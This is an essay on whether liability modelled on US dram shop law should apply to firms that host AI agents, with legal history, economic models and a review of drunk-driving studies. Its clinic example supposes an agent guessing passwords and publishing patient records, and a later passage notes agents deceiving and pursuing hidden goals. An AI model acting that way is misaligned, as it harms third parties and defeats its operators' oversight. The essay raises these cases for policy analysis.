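# Can venue-style liability for compute providers reduce harm from AI agents?

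## Dram shop liability, AI agents and the firms that run them

Dram shop liability, which applies in most US states, makes a seller of alcohol pay for harm done by a customer it served unlawfully, usually one who was visibly drunk or under age. "Dram shop" is an old term for a bar, and a dram is a small measure of spirits. Versions of the rule date from the mid-nineteenth century, and researchers have studied its effects for decades. The Community Guide's *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, a summary of findings by a US public health task force, reports a median fall of 6.4% in alcohol-related road deaths.

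AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, in pursuit of a goal with little step-by-step direction. They mostly run on computers owned by firms that can refuse to serve them, much as a bar can refuse to serve a drinker. It is an open question whether a rule like dram shop liability would reduce harm if it applied to these firms, and the record of dram shop liability is a natural place to look for evidence.

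In a real dram shop case, Michael Eaton began drinking at a restaurant in Gaithersburg, Maryland, at 5 pm on August 21, 2008. By about 10 pm he had allegedly ordered fourteen bottles of beer and two drinks of hard liquor. He left, came back 45 minutes later, and allegedly ordered three more beers and a tequila before his server stopped serving him. He refused an employee's offer to call a cab. According to the complaint, he then drove into the back of a family's car on the interstate and killed one of the daughters. The family sued the restaurant.

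Suppose a small marketing firm rents a server by the hour and uses it to run an agent that compiles sales contacts. On Monday the agent runs out of public directories and starts guessing passwords on a clinic's booking system. On Tuesday the clinic sends a complaint to the rental company's abuse address, where nobody reads it. By Thursday the agent has copied several thousand patient records to a public web page. The clinic never dealt with the rental company, just as the family never dealt with the restaurant. In both cases, a business kept selling after a warning that it received or could have received.

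### How a dram shop claim works

A dram shop claim is a private lawsuit. The state imposes no penalty of its own, so the retailer is held liable only if an injured person sues. *Dram Shop Liability* (2022), a chapter on under-age drinking in a US government report, says the rule is meant to deter retailers from making illegal sales and to compensate the people those sales injure. Victims typically sue the drinker first and turn to the retailer when the drinker is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full.

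What the victim has to prove varies by state. In New Jersey, judges can draw on a model instruction for juries, New Jersey Courts' *Tavern Keepers Serving Minors and Intoxicated Persons* (2010), which breaks the claim into four elements:

1. The bar served alcohol to the customer.
2. At that moment the customer was visibly drunk, or the bar knew or should have known that the customer was a minor.
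3. The service was a proximate cause of the injury. It need not be the only cause, but it must be a substantial factor.
4. The injury was a foreseeable consequence of the service. The bar need not have foreseen this particular crash, only that kind of event.

The second element, that the customer was "visibly intoxicated", requires a perceptible act that showed clear signs of drunkenness. The test is what staff could see rather than how much alcohol was in the customer's blood, so a bar is not liable on this ground for serving someone who is dangerously drunk but shows no sign of it. But if jurors find that the bar served a visibly drunk customer, they must find it negligent, however well it ran the rest of its business.

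What staff know about a customer can take the place of visible signs of intoxication. Selling alcohol to a minor is negligent however sober the minor is, because the legislature considered minors as a class more likely to become drunk and dangerous. If staff know that an adult patron is an alcoholic, their duty to refuse service may begin well before the patron shows any sign of intoxication.

New Jersey courts also tell jurors to divide the fault by percentages, and the bar pays no more than its own share. (Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole award from any liable party.) In an ordinary drunk-driving case, the bar is responsible for the decision to drive, because a drunk person is presumed unable to judge the risk, and the driver is responsible for having drunk that much. That presumption does not apply when a patron assaults somebody. Jurors then weigh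 the patron's capacity to hold back and any predisposition to violence, which can shift blame from the bar to the patron. Deliberate harm is therefore a harder case for this kind of rule than harm caused by impaired judgment.

### From the drinker alone to the seller

For most of its history, the common law, which judges build up case by case, held only the drinker liable for injuries that drinking led to. Courts reasoned that the drinking caused the injury and that the sale was too remote a cause to count. *Seibel v. Leach*, a 1939 Wisconsin decision, restates the rule in those terms. Maryland's highest court wrote in 1951 that "Human beings, drunk or sober, are responsible for their own torts" (wrongs for which the victim can sue).

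Legislatures acted first. In 1849 Wisconsin made tavern keepers who regularly supplied known drunkards liable for the local welfare costs of supporting them, and let the drunkards' families sue for lost income. According to Ranney's *Demon rum and Sunday lager*, German settlers argued that the law undermined individual responsibility, a mob attacked the house of the senator who had sponsored it, and the legislature replaced it with a milder law in 1851. Computing firms could raise the same objection, arguing that whoever set an agent its task should answer for what it did. Hurst's 1988 review of the law, *The Dram Shop*, reports that Indiana passed its own act in 1853 and that similar acts followed across the country.

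The courts followed about a century later, and the leading case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959). Robert Nichols, aged about 18, drank at four Newark taverns one night in November 1957. He left the last at about 2 am and within twenty minutes collided with a car driven by Arthur Rappaport, who died of his injuries. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the taverns because New Jersey recognized no such liability. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, even though the state had no dram shop statute, having repealed its Prohibition-era one in 1934.

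The court based its ruling on ordinary negligence law, which already held people responsible for creating a risk that someone else would foreseeably turn into harm. It cited a seller who lent a rifle to a child, and a taxi company whose cab was stolen and crashed after being left unattended with the key in the ignition. Because people drive to and from taverns, a tavern keeper who serves a drunk or a minor creates a similar risk. A seller who neither knew nor had reason to know of the customer's condition is not liable, and any seller can meet the duty by taking due care. The court also thought the ruling would probably make licensees substantially more diligent, but its opinion offered no evidence for this.

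*Rappaport* departed from the rule that the vast majority of US courts then applied, as Cahn's *New Common Law Dramshop Rule* noted soon afterwards. Many courts later followed *Rappaport*, and tavern owners and insurers asked legislatures for relief. By Hurst's account, nineteen states passed dram shop laws in 1986 alone, most of which restricted liability. Indiana's new statute required "actual knowledge" that the customer was visibly drunk. This was a large change from "should have known", because a bar could avoid actual knowledge by not looking at its customers.

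### How the states differ now

Dram shop liability varies by state. ChangeLab Solutions' *2021 PSR Update* (2021), a legal survey by a public health nonprofit, classifies 21 jurisdictions (counting the District of Columbia) as having the liability with no major limitation at the start of 2021. Another 24 had at least one major limitation: a heavier burden of proof, a cap on damages, or a restriction on who may be sued. Delaware, Kansas, Maryland, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia had no such liability. Counts vary with the definition, and FindLaw, a legal information site, adds Louisiana and Nebraska to the states without dram shop laws as of 2025. CAMY, a research center on alcohol marketing and youth, reports that the number of states with unrestricted liability for serving drunk adults fell from 25 in 1989 to 21 in 2011.

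Some states have odd versions of these laws. According to Nolo's *Dram Shop Laws*, South Dakota's legislature has declared by statute that drinking alcohol, not selling it, causes any resulting injuries. Wisconsin makes it a crime to serve a drunk patron but rarely enforces the ban, and it gives the server civil immunity. Weigel (2013) wants the legislature to end this combination.

Maryland's refusal is the best argued, and it decided the Gaithersburg case. In *William J. Warr, Jr., et al. v. JMGM Group, LLC* (2013), the Court of Appeals of Maryland ruled against the family by four votes to three. The majority held that foreseeing harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A defendant has a duty to prevent harm by a third person only if a special relationship gave the defendant control over that person, and the majority found that a tavern does not control whether its patron drives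 or walks.

### The firms behind an agent

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. The software sends the model a task, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carries out the action, reports the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is done or somebody stops it. Up to five parties share this work.

- The developer trained the model.
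- The inference provider runs the model on its machines and sells access to the outputs. Every request an agent makes to the model passes through those machines.
- The compute provider rents out processors and storage. It knows who pays and how much capacity they use, but may not know what software the customer runs.
- The agent platform supplies the surrounding software: the tools, the memory, the accounts the agent logs in with, and sometimes a coordinating agent that hands out work to others.
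- The operator sets the agent its task and runs it.

Inference providers, compute providers and agent platforms can all be called "hosts", because each runs other parties' agents, or the models behind them, on its machines.

The roles often overlap. A developer that sells access to its own model is also an inference provider, and if it offers a ready-made agent on its own servers, it fills every role except the operator's. But most agent products use models from outside suppliers or build on open-source projects, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025). An operator can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own hardware. A rule on hosts would then apply to nobody, because there is no host.

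### Three routes to harm

An agent may do harm because its operator wants it to. An operator who sets an agent to steal passwords is like a bar patron who came for a fight. That operator has good reason to hide the agent's purpose and to move to another host when one refuses service.

An agent may also act against its operator's wishes, as in the clinic example. Gabison and Xian give one ordinary reason, which is that it is impractical to write instructions for every situation an agent might meet, and the gaps lead to side effects. They also list behavior that makes oversight harder, including deception and the pursuit of hidden goals. In such cases, a host that sees trouble can warn the operator, who will usually want to stop the agent.

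Finally, an agent may have no reachable operator. The operator may have used a false name, live outside the courts' jurisdiction, or have forgotten about the agent while a prepaid account keeps it running. Nobody can then be warned or made to pay a judgment. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof drinker, and the host may be the only party left that can stop the agent or pay damages.

### Venue-style liability

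Venue-style liability makes a host liable for harm done by an agent or customer that it kept serving after it knew, or should have known, of signs of danger. A host that rents a server to a stranger on Monday, with no sign of trouble, is not liable for harm done that night. If it receives a credible complaint on Tuesday and the server is still running on Thursday, it can be liable for harm that its continued service helped to cause. As in dram shop law, the service must also be a substantial factor in the injury, and the injury must be of a foreseeable kind.

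Product liability, unlike venue-style liability, depends on a defect, which in US law may be in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. A victim can claim against anyone in the supply chain (Gabison and Xian). Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents largely fit this existing law, with refinements such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That analysis covers developers and deployers (roughly, operators), whereas venue-style liability concerns a third party's conduct while the agent is running. A host that ignored complaints about a thief could be liable even if the model the thief used had no defect. When a defective model fails without warning, the developer may be liable while the host is not.

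Strict liability makes a party pay however careful it was, so under such a rule the host would owe for Monday night as well. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some dram shop laws are also called strict liability. New York City Bar's *Dram Shop (Alcohol) Liability* calls a violation in New York a strict liability tort, since vendors have an absolute duty not to sell to the forbidden groups. But the victim must still show that the vendor sold to somebody visibly drunk or apparently under age, so the claim still depends on a warning sign.

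| In the bar | Possible counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Inference provider, agent platform or compute provider | Fair for the inference provider, which handles every request; doubtful for a compute provider that cannot tell what it is running |
| Server | Monitoring software and abuse staff | Doubtful: a server faces the customer, while a host may supply an agent for days with no person looking |
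| Drinker | Operator, agent, or both | Doubtful: the drinker pays, decides and does the damage, and here those roles can separate |
| Victim | The person or firm the agent harms | Good: usually a stranger to the seller in both cases |

Nothing a compute provider supplies closely resembles alcohol. Alcohol makes a customer dangerous, so each refusal leaves him less drunk than he would have been. Processor time only keeps an agent running and does not make it more inclined to cause harm, so a host that supplies it has not created the danger in the way a bartender has.

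Compute providers have more control over agents than taverns have over patrons, which strengthens the case for holding providers liable. The Maryland judges refused to hold a tavern liable because it has no control over a patron who has walked out to the car. An agent is still running on the provider's machines while it does the damage, so the provider can shut it off partway through. But shutting off one rented machine stops the harm only if no copy of the agent is running on another.

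## When making a third party liable should prevent harm

The economic case for liability is that people take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Dram shop liability can also make the bar that served a drunk driver pay for a crash it could have made less likely. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this "gatekeeper liability", meaning liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. It usually adds to the wrongdoer's own liability rather than replacing it.

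### When the wrongdoer's own liability is not enough

There is little need for a gatekeeper rule when the wrongdoer is easy to find, can pay, and can bargain with the gatekeeper. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, illustrate this with a delivery driver and the retailer that employs him. Suppose a daily inspection of the van is worth its cost. If the driver is liable for crashes, he will ask for the inspection or for higher wages to cover his risk. If the retailer is liable, it will inspect the van without being asked. The inspection happens whichever party is liable.

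Now suppose the driver has only $5,000 and could easily do $500,000 of damage. The retailer can leave the liability with him, so together they face a bill of at most $5,000 and take too little care. They also take too little care if witnesses recognize the company's van but nobody can identify the driver.

A bar and its customer are in a similar position. A drunk driver may have few assets, and the prospect of a lawsuit probably has little influence on him once he is drunk. Neither he nor the bar can bargain in advance with the stranger he will hit.

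None of this shows that the bar is the right party to add. Lichtman and Posner look mainly at control, meaning whether the third party is well placed to detect or deter the harm. An employer can screen and train its drivers, so it should answer for their crashes at work, but not for the fights they pick in bars on their own time, over which it has no special influence. They also consider how much of a risky activity takes place. Even a retailer that can do nothing more to prevent crashes should arguably pay for some of them, because that would make deliveries more expensive and so reduce their number.

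Being able to control the harm is not enough to justify liability either. A telephone company could probably catch some crank callers by monitoring calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner think the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would outweigh the benefit.

The state could also regulate sellers directly, through licences and inspections. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Bartenders can see their customers, so they know more about the risk than an official does, which favors liability. Courts also get involved only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit careful bars too. But inspectors can act before anyone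 is hurt, even if the seller could not pay damages. Dram shop liability combines the two approaches, since the state decides in advance which sales are unlawful and leaves victims to enforce the rule by suing.

### The host's choice

A bar that cares only about money will refuse a customer when it expects serving him to cost more than it earns. The condition is

p × q × D > π

where p is the extra chance of harm if the bar serves him, q is the chance that the bar is liable if the harm occurs, D is the damages it would then pay, and π (pi) is the profit from serving him. The same condition applies to any host.

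In an example with invented figures, a visibly drunk customer wants three more drinks, on which the bar would make $15. The drinks add a 1 in 2,000 chance that he causes a serious crash, the bar would be liable for one such crash in five, and the damages would be $1 million. The expected cost of serving him is 1/2,000 × 1/5 × $1,000,000 = $100, so the bar refuses. Each other row in the table changes one input.

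| Case | Chance of liability after a crash | Damages the bar itself pays | Expected cost of serving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $1,000,000 | $100 | Refuse |
| Weaker proof | 2% | $1,000,000 | $10 | Serve |
| Damages cap | 20% | $100,000 | $10 | Serve |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | 20% | $0 | $0 | Serve |

"Weaker proof" means victims find it harder to prove their case, perhaps because the law requires actual knowledge, as Indiana's does, or because nobody remembers how the customer looked.

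A change in the law affects this decision only if it moves the expected cost across $15. With a cap of $250,000, the expected cost would be $25 and the bar would still refuse. It would serve the customer only if the cap were below $150,000. Because bars and customers differ, lowering a state's cap should change the practice of some bars but not others.

The profit at stake may be much more than $15. If the customer is a regular who will bring in another $2,000, and there is a one in ten chance that a refusal makes him stop coming, refusing him costs the bar $215 on average. The bar would then serve him, even with no cap and no insurance. The person who decides may also have different incentives from the owner, because a server loses a tip by refusing and does not usually pay the damages.

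Even at the starting point, the bar bears only part of the risk. If the crash does $1 million of harm, serving this customer causes $500 of expected harm, but the bar expects to pay only $100, because four victims in five recover nothing from it. To make the bar bear the full $500, courts would have to award each victim who does recover five times the harm.

### Why a liable host may refuse too many customers

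A host deciding whether to refuse a customer considers its own loss but not the customer's. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) illustrates the consequences with a website that publishes photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, but one in ten infringes a copyright, and each infringement causes 1,000 in harm. The owner can choose between two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. Filter A blocks half of the infringing photographs and no lawful ones. Filter B blocks 60% of the infringing photographs but also 10% of the lawful ones.

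Suppose first that the owner runs the site on her own computer and pays for all the harm. With filter A, she keeps 95% of her photographs, worth 190 on average. She pays 20 for the filter and expects to pay 50 for the infringements it misses, which leaves her with 120. Now suppose she is judgment-proof and rents space from a host for a fixed fee. The host is liable for every infringement and loses nothing when it removes a photograph.

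| Filter | Owner's net gain per photograph, if she hosts the site | Host's cost per photograph, if it hosts the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A | 120 | 70 |
| B | 110 | 60 |

The host chooses B, although the owner would choose A, which is also best for everyone taken together. Out of 1,000 photographs, B stops ten more infringements than A but blocks 90 lawful photographs. A host that suspends customers whenever their activity looks suspicious could likewise cut off entire lawful businesses.

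Lower damages do not solve this problem. A host on a fixed fee loses nothing by removing one more photograph, so it will remove a doubtful one to avoid even a small penalty. Hamdani thought lower penalties could work where the host takes a share of the customer's revenue, as an auction site does. In his example, a host that takes 10% of the revenue prefers filter A to filter B if the penalty is below 200. But he did not consider whether the host would use a filter at all. At a penalty of 200 it would do better without a filter, and on these figures no penalty makes A its best choice.

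Lichtman and Posner replied that Hamdani had misdescribed the problem. Almost no seller captures the full value of what it sells, since most buyers would have paid more than the price, and nobody treats that as a reason to exempt sellers in general from liability. They saw the real difficulty as the benefit an internet subscriber brings to people who do not pay for the subscription, such as merchants and friends. But restaurants also benefit neighboring shops by bringing them customers, and cities do not waive the health code to encourage restaurants. If higher prices would drive away too many subscribers, Lichtman and Posner would rather subsidize access than reduce liability.

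Their reply is persuasive where a host can charge for the risk it takes on. In Hamdani's example, switching from filter B to the milder filter A is worth 20 to the customer and costs the host 10, so both would gain if the customer paid an extra 15 for the switch. Hamdani accepted this but doubted that hosts and customers could make the bargain work. Customers cannot easily check which filter a host uses. Users of Microsoft's Hotmail email service, for example, took months to learn that it was deliberately blocking some of their outgoing messages. A host that promises to monitor lightly also gives future plaintiffs evidence to use against it. And a customer may have chosen the supplier for reasons unrelated to filtering. When the band Metallica sued Yale in 2000 over students' use of the music-sharing service Napster, Yale blocked the service, and few students would have changed university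 because of that.

Charging for risk may also drive away harmless customers. Hosts that cannot tell risky customers from safe ones have to raise the price for everyone. A thief who expects to make thousands of dollars from a rented server will pay an extra $50 a month, but a student with a hobby project may not. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that higher prices could drive out only the law-abiding clients. He added that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, so the outcome depends on how well they can do so.

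### What a negligence rule changes

Under strict liability, the host pays for every infringement its filter misses, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court decides that filter A is reasonable, a host that uses A pays 20 for the filter and nothing for the infringements it misses. Filter B also costs 20, so the host no longer saves anything by choosing B over A.

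Negligence works only if the court requires the right filter. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, it must also estimate how much monitoring costs, how much wrongdoing it catches and how much lawful activity it blocks. A host that cannot predict the court's decision may use a stricter filter to be safe, because it loses nothing from the extra blocking. A regulator could give hosts more certainty by publishing the standard in advance, but Hamdani notes that such a standard may be obsolete by the time anyone applies it.

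Dram shop law already establishes which warning signs count, so jurors don't have to work out most of them themselves. Courts have no equally settled list of warning signs for the customers of compute providers.

Lawmakers could instead make hosts liable only for what they actually know about. This removes most of the incentive to block too much, but it gives hosts a reason not to look, as Indiana's rule does for bars. A "should have known" test removes that reason, but it again requires deciding how hard a host should look.

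Even a negligence rule may discourage some investigation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits AI developers better than the alternatives, partly because it takes more account of an activity's benefits to other people. But he also expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so he wants government or independent experts to check their work in advance. Liability could similarly discourage a host from writing internal abuse reports, since a victim's lawyer could use them to show what the host knew.

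Victims can take precautions too. If hosts paid for all the harm, a clinic would have less reason to fix weak passwords. Lichtman and Posner suggest reducing or denying a victim's award when the victim was also careless. New Jersey law, which divides fault by percentages, can have this effect.

### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance weakens deterrence when the premium does not depend on the bar's conduct. Suppose the bar in the example gets 300 requests a year from visibly drunk customers. If it serves them all, it makes $4,500 and adds $30,000 in expected claims. An insurer that cannot tell this bar from a careful one will charge both the same premium, perhaps $15,000. The careless bar keeps its $4,500, and the careful bar pays for part of the damage.

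If the insurer can see how each bar behaves, the result reverses. It charges the first bar $30,000 more than a bar that refuses all drunk customers, so the bar would have to pay $30,000 to earn $4,500 in profit. The bar then has as strong an incentive to refuse them as it would without insurance, but it pays a yearly bill instead of facing a rare disaster. A less informed insurer can still give a discount for staff training, raise the premium after a claim, or make the bar pay the first part of each claim. The last of these may do little, because if the bar pays the first $10,000, its expected cost of serving one drunk customer rises only from nothing to $1.

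Insurance with a well-judged premium can deter a bar with few assets more than no insurance would. A bar worth $100,000 that can go bankrupt will never pay more than $100,000, so it serves the customer, like the bar with the damages cap in the table above. If the law requires it to buy full cover at a price that reflects its conduct, it has to take account of the whole $1 million.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) hope for something similar with AI. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, they suggest tying AI developers' premiums to safety standards, just as car insurers already give discounts for safe driving. They also see limits, because a catastrophe could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and many products that depend on one model could fail together. Insurers are wary of such linked losses. Lichtman and Posner reported in 2004 that insurers refused to provide substantial cover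 against computer viruses for this reason. A bar's insurer faces less of this risk, because one drunk driver's crash does not make another more likely.

### Six conditions for success

The theory predicts that making a host liable will do more good than harm when six conditions are met. The conditions are matters of degree, but a serious failure of any one can undo much of the benefit.

1. **There are visible signs of danger before the harm occurs.** If dangerous customers look like all the others, a host can only accept the risk, raise everyone's price or turn people away almost at random.

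2. **The host has the power to refuse.** It must be able to stop serving the customer in time, and the customer must need what it withholds. Some firms give up this power on purpose. Lichtman and Posner criticize courts for accepting the arrangement in which a taxi business makes each cab a separate company, and they would treat any self-imposed lack of control with suspicion.

3. **Victims can trace the harm to the host.** Otherwise q is close to zero, however large the damages. Harm spread thinly over many people has the same effect, because none of them loses enough to sue, though a class action or a government lawsuit may help. Where several hosts were at fault, joint and several liability means that the victim has to find only one of them.

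4. **The defendant is solvent.** It needs enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm it might help to cause. Otherwise the limit of its wealth works like a cap on damages.

5. **There is little displacement.** In the bar example, a refusal prevents $500 of expected harm if the customer gives up and goes home. If 60% of refused customers get the same drinks at another bar, the average refusal prevents only $200. The first bar escapes liability either way, so the rule gives it no reason to care where they go. Lichtman and Posner discuss a similar problem on the internet, where criminals can route their attacks through whichever country has the weakest rules. They answer that providers in other countries can still filter some of what arrives.

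6. **Mistaken refusals cost little.** A sober customer who is wrongly refused a drink has a worse evening. A lawful business that wrongly loses its server may be unable to trade until somebody restores it.

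## Comparisons of drunk-driving deaths between states

If dram shop liability makes bars more careful, states with it should have fewer drunk-driving deaths than they would without it. Researchers can't observe a state both with and without the liability in the same year, so they compare states that have it with states that don't. Most of this work dates from the 1990s.

### How a panel study works

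A panel study follows many states over many years, comparing them both with one another and with their own earlier years. On its own, comparing Nevada, which has no dram shop liability, with New Jersey in a single year would mostly measure other differences, such as how far people drive. Comparing only one state before and after it adopted liability would also pick up everything else that changed. In the 1980s, for example, cars were becoming safer and drunk driving less acceptable across the country.

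Suppose, with invented figures, that a state had 300 drunk-driving deaths in the year before it adopted liability and 252 a few years later. Over the same period, deaths in a group of states without liability fell by 10%, from 400 to 360. If deaths in the first state had also fallen by 10%, it would have had 270. It had 252, which is 6.7% fewer, and that difference is the estimated effect of liability.

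With 48 states that change their laws in different years, researchers make this comparison with a regression. A typical one has the form

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × liability + γ × other factors + error

where liability is 1 if the state had it that year and 0 if it did not. If β is −0.064, deaths are about 6% lower with liability than without it. The state effect accounts for anything that stays the same in a state, such as long rural roads. The year effect accounts for anything that changes everywhere at once, such as safer cars.

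Neither accounts for a change that comes to some states and not others. During the 1980s, states raised their drinking ages, passed seat-belt laws and toughened the penalties for drunk driving, and recessions hit some of them harder than others. Researchers have to measure each of these changes and include it in the regression. If they leave out one that coincided with the arrival of dram shop liability, the estimated effect of liability will include the effect of that change.

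### What the reviewers found

The main summary of this research, and the source of the 6.4% figure, is a 2011 review by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*. They searched for work published up to October 2007 and found eleven studies that met their standards. Ten compared US states, and the other followed two lawsuits in Texas.

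| Outcome | Studies | Change with dram shop liability |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related road deaths | 6 | Median fall of 6.4% (range 3.7% to 11.3%) |
| All road deaths | 2 | Median fall of 4.8% |
| Road deaths among under-age drinkers | 4 | Falls of 2.2% to 13.0% |
| Binge drinking | 2 | Falls of 1.2% and 2.4%, neither statistically significant |

One study also found significantly fewer homicides and deaths from alcohol-related illness in states with dram shop liability. The reviewers found no study that weighed the costs of this liability against its benefits.

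*Determinants for Drunk Driving Recidivism* reports that alcohol-impaired driving crashes killed 13,524 people in the United States in 2022, or an average of about 265 for each state and the District of Columbia. If a state with 265 such deaths a year adopted liability and the median estimate of a 6.4% reduction applied, it would have about 17 fewer deaths a year. At the two ends of the range, it would have 10 or 30 fewer.

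One or two years of data from one state are not enough to detect a fall of 17 deaths, because chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 265 by about 16 in either direction. Researchers therefore have to pool data from many states.

### The studies behind the median

The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, an evidence table accompanying the review, gives each study's data and results. The six studies behind the 6.4% figure are a paper by Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman (1993); Ruhm's *Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities* (1995); two 1999 papers by Benson, Mast and Rasmussen; Young and Likens's *Alcohol regulation and auto fatalities* (2000); and a survey-based paper by Stout and colleagues (2000).

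| Study | Years of data | Outcome | Estimated fall | 95% interval, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaloupka and colleagues | 1982–88 | Deaths of drivers who had been drinking | 3.7% | |
| Ruhm | 1982–88 | Night-time road deaths | 7.5% | |
| Benson and colleagues | 1984–92 | Drivers in fatal crashes with over 0.1% blood alcohol | 6.4% | 0.2% to 12.9% |
| Mast and colleagues | 1984–92 | Alcohol-related road deaths | 8.8% | |
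| Young and Likens | 1982–90 | Alcohol-related road deaths | 11.3% | 6.0% to 18.0% |
| Stout and colleagues | 1984–95 | Odds that a drinker reports drinking and driving | 3.8% | 1% to 7% |

These outcomes differ, and the last is not a count of deaths. The median of the six figures is also about 7%, slightly above the published 6.4%. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. For example, Benson and colleagues' interval runs from almost no effect to twice the median.

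Chaloupka and colleagues used federal records of fatal crashes in the 48 contiguous states to study two groups: drivers killed between midnight and 4 am, when many drivers have been drinking, and drivers killed with more than 0.05% alcohol in their blood. Liability was associated with 2.5% fewer deaths in the first group and 3.7% fewer in the second. For drivers aged 18 to 20, the reductions were 5.3% and 5.7%, but the Community Guide table is inconsistent about whether these were statistically significant. The result for all ages was significant in a model that included only a limited set of other drunk-driving laws, so it may partly reflect the effects of laws the model left out.

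Whetten-Goldstein and colleagues (2000) used more years of data, from 1984 to 1995, and described the law in more detail. They separated liability for serving minors from liability for serving obviously drunk adults, and recorded whether a bar could defend itself by showing responsible business practices. Liability for serving drunk adults was associated with lower rates of all three kinds of death they measured: single-car night-time deaths, alcohol-related deaths and total road deaths. Liability for serving minors was associated with fewer deaths among people below the drinking age. The reviewers could not convert these results into a percentage, so their median leaves out one of the more informative studies.

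Crash records of this kind do not show where a driver drank. Holding bars liable can do little about people who get drunk at home, so a 6.4% fall in all drunk-driving deaths implies a larger fall in deaths involving drivers who drank in bars. If those drivers accounted for half of all drunk-driving deaths, that fall would have to be nearly 13%.

### Other changes in the same years

Ruhm tested how much estimates like these depend on what a researcher controls for. He used the same states and seven years as Chaloupka and colleagues, and found that reasonable changes to the model could change the results considerably. He was most concerned about models that left out grassroots campaigns against drunk driving, other new laws that reduced road deaths, or the state of the economy.

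A group that lobbies for dram shop liability will probably lobby for tougher drunk-driving sentences too, and its publicity may persuade some people not to drive drunk. Either could reduce deaths around the time the liability law passes, even if no bar changes how it serves alcohol. A regression that controls for the sentencing law but not the publicity will still overestimate the effect of liability.

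In Ruhm's preferred models, most alcohol regulations had little or no effect on road deaths. Higher beer taxes were associated with fewer deaths, and this result was fairly consistent across models. Yet the review lists his study as finding that dram shop liability reduced night-time deaths by 7.5%. Both findings can be right if liability was an exception among the regulations. Liability also had a stronger effect on night-time deaths than on total road deaths, as expected if it works by reducing drunkenness. But Ruhm had shown how much such estimates depend on the model, so the 7.5% deserves less confidence than its place in the table suggests.

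Young and Likens reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same 48 states and two more years of data. None of their estimates for beer taxes or prices differed significantly from zero, while dram shop laws, seat-belt laws and the minimum drinking age were typically associated with significantly fewer deaths. The two careful analyses covered mostly the same crashes but disagreed about whether taxes or laws had mattered. Both associated dram shop liability with fewer deaths, though one estimate was 50% larger than the other.

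The figures for all road deaths give another reason for caution. In the 1980s, roughly half of US road deaths involved alcohol. If liability reduced those deaths by 6.4% and did not affect the rest, total deaths should have fallen by about 3%. The two studies that measured total deaths found a fall of nearly 5%. The difference could be due to chance, since the intervals are wide, or roads may have been becoming safer for other reasons in the states that had liability.

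### Eleven studies of the same few years

These eleven studies share most of their data, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if each had used separate data. All cover the years 1984 to 1988, and none has data from after 1995. The economist F. A. Sloan co-wrote five, including both studies of total road deaths, and Benson, Mast and Rasmussen wrote another two.

Rammohan and colleagues acknowledged that the studies were not entirely independent, but pointed out that the models used different controls and examined different outcomes. This offers some protection, because if the result depended on one researcher's choice of controls, some of the other studies should not have found it. However, if something nobody measured was reducing deaths in the states with liability during the mid-1980s, all eleven studies would contain the same error, and their agreement would not reveal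 it.

The reviewers also left out unpublished manuscripts. Studies that find no effect may be harder to publish, which would make the median somewhat too high.

### A single variable for many kinds of law

Most of these studies record only whether a state has liability, so they group laws that have major limitations with laws that have none. Their estimates therefore average the effects of strong and weak laws, and a legislature drafting a rule for compute providers could not tell from them which version to copy.

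It is also hard to say when dram shop liability began in each state. In New Jersey, a court created it rather than a statute, and most of the laws that nineteen states passed in 1986, in the middle of the study period, restricted it. A researcher who counted only statutes could have recorded some of these states as gaining liability in the year their legislatures narrowed it, and then mistaken any later fall in deaths for evidence that liability reduces them.

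Stout and colleagues found that people were more likely to drink heavily and to drink and drive in states that let adult drinkers sue the bar over their own injuries. One explanation is that drinkers take less care when somebody else may have to pay for their injuries. A liability rule for compute providers raises a similar question about whether operators should be able to sue their provider for damage their own agents did to them.

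### Fewer deaths without clearly less drinking

Dram shop liability is supposed to reduce deaths by changing how bars serve alcohol, so it should also reduce heavy drinking. In the two studies that used survey data on binge drinking, the estimated reductions were only 1.2% and 2.4%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Stout and colleagues' survey is weaker evidence against the law than it may seem. In surveys that Rammohan and colleagues cite, about a third of binge drinkers had their latest binge in a bar, club or restaurant. If liability reduced binges in those places by 6.4% and did not change binges elsewhere, total binge drinking would fall by about 2%. Stout and colleagues' interval runs from a fall of 4% to a rise of 2%, so their survey could not distinguish a 2% fall from no effect.

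The same survey did find a significant fall in drinking and driving. Bars may have responded to liability partly by calling taxis for drunk customers, which would prevent crashes without reducing drinking. But police checkpoints and licence suspensions also discourage drunk driving more than drinking, so the surveys would look much the same if those measures had caused the fall in deaths. A clear fall in binge drinking at bars but not elsewhere would have helped to show whether liability was the cause, but neither study measured this.

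### Why the reviewers called the evidence strong

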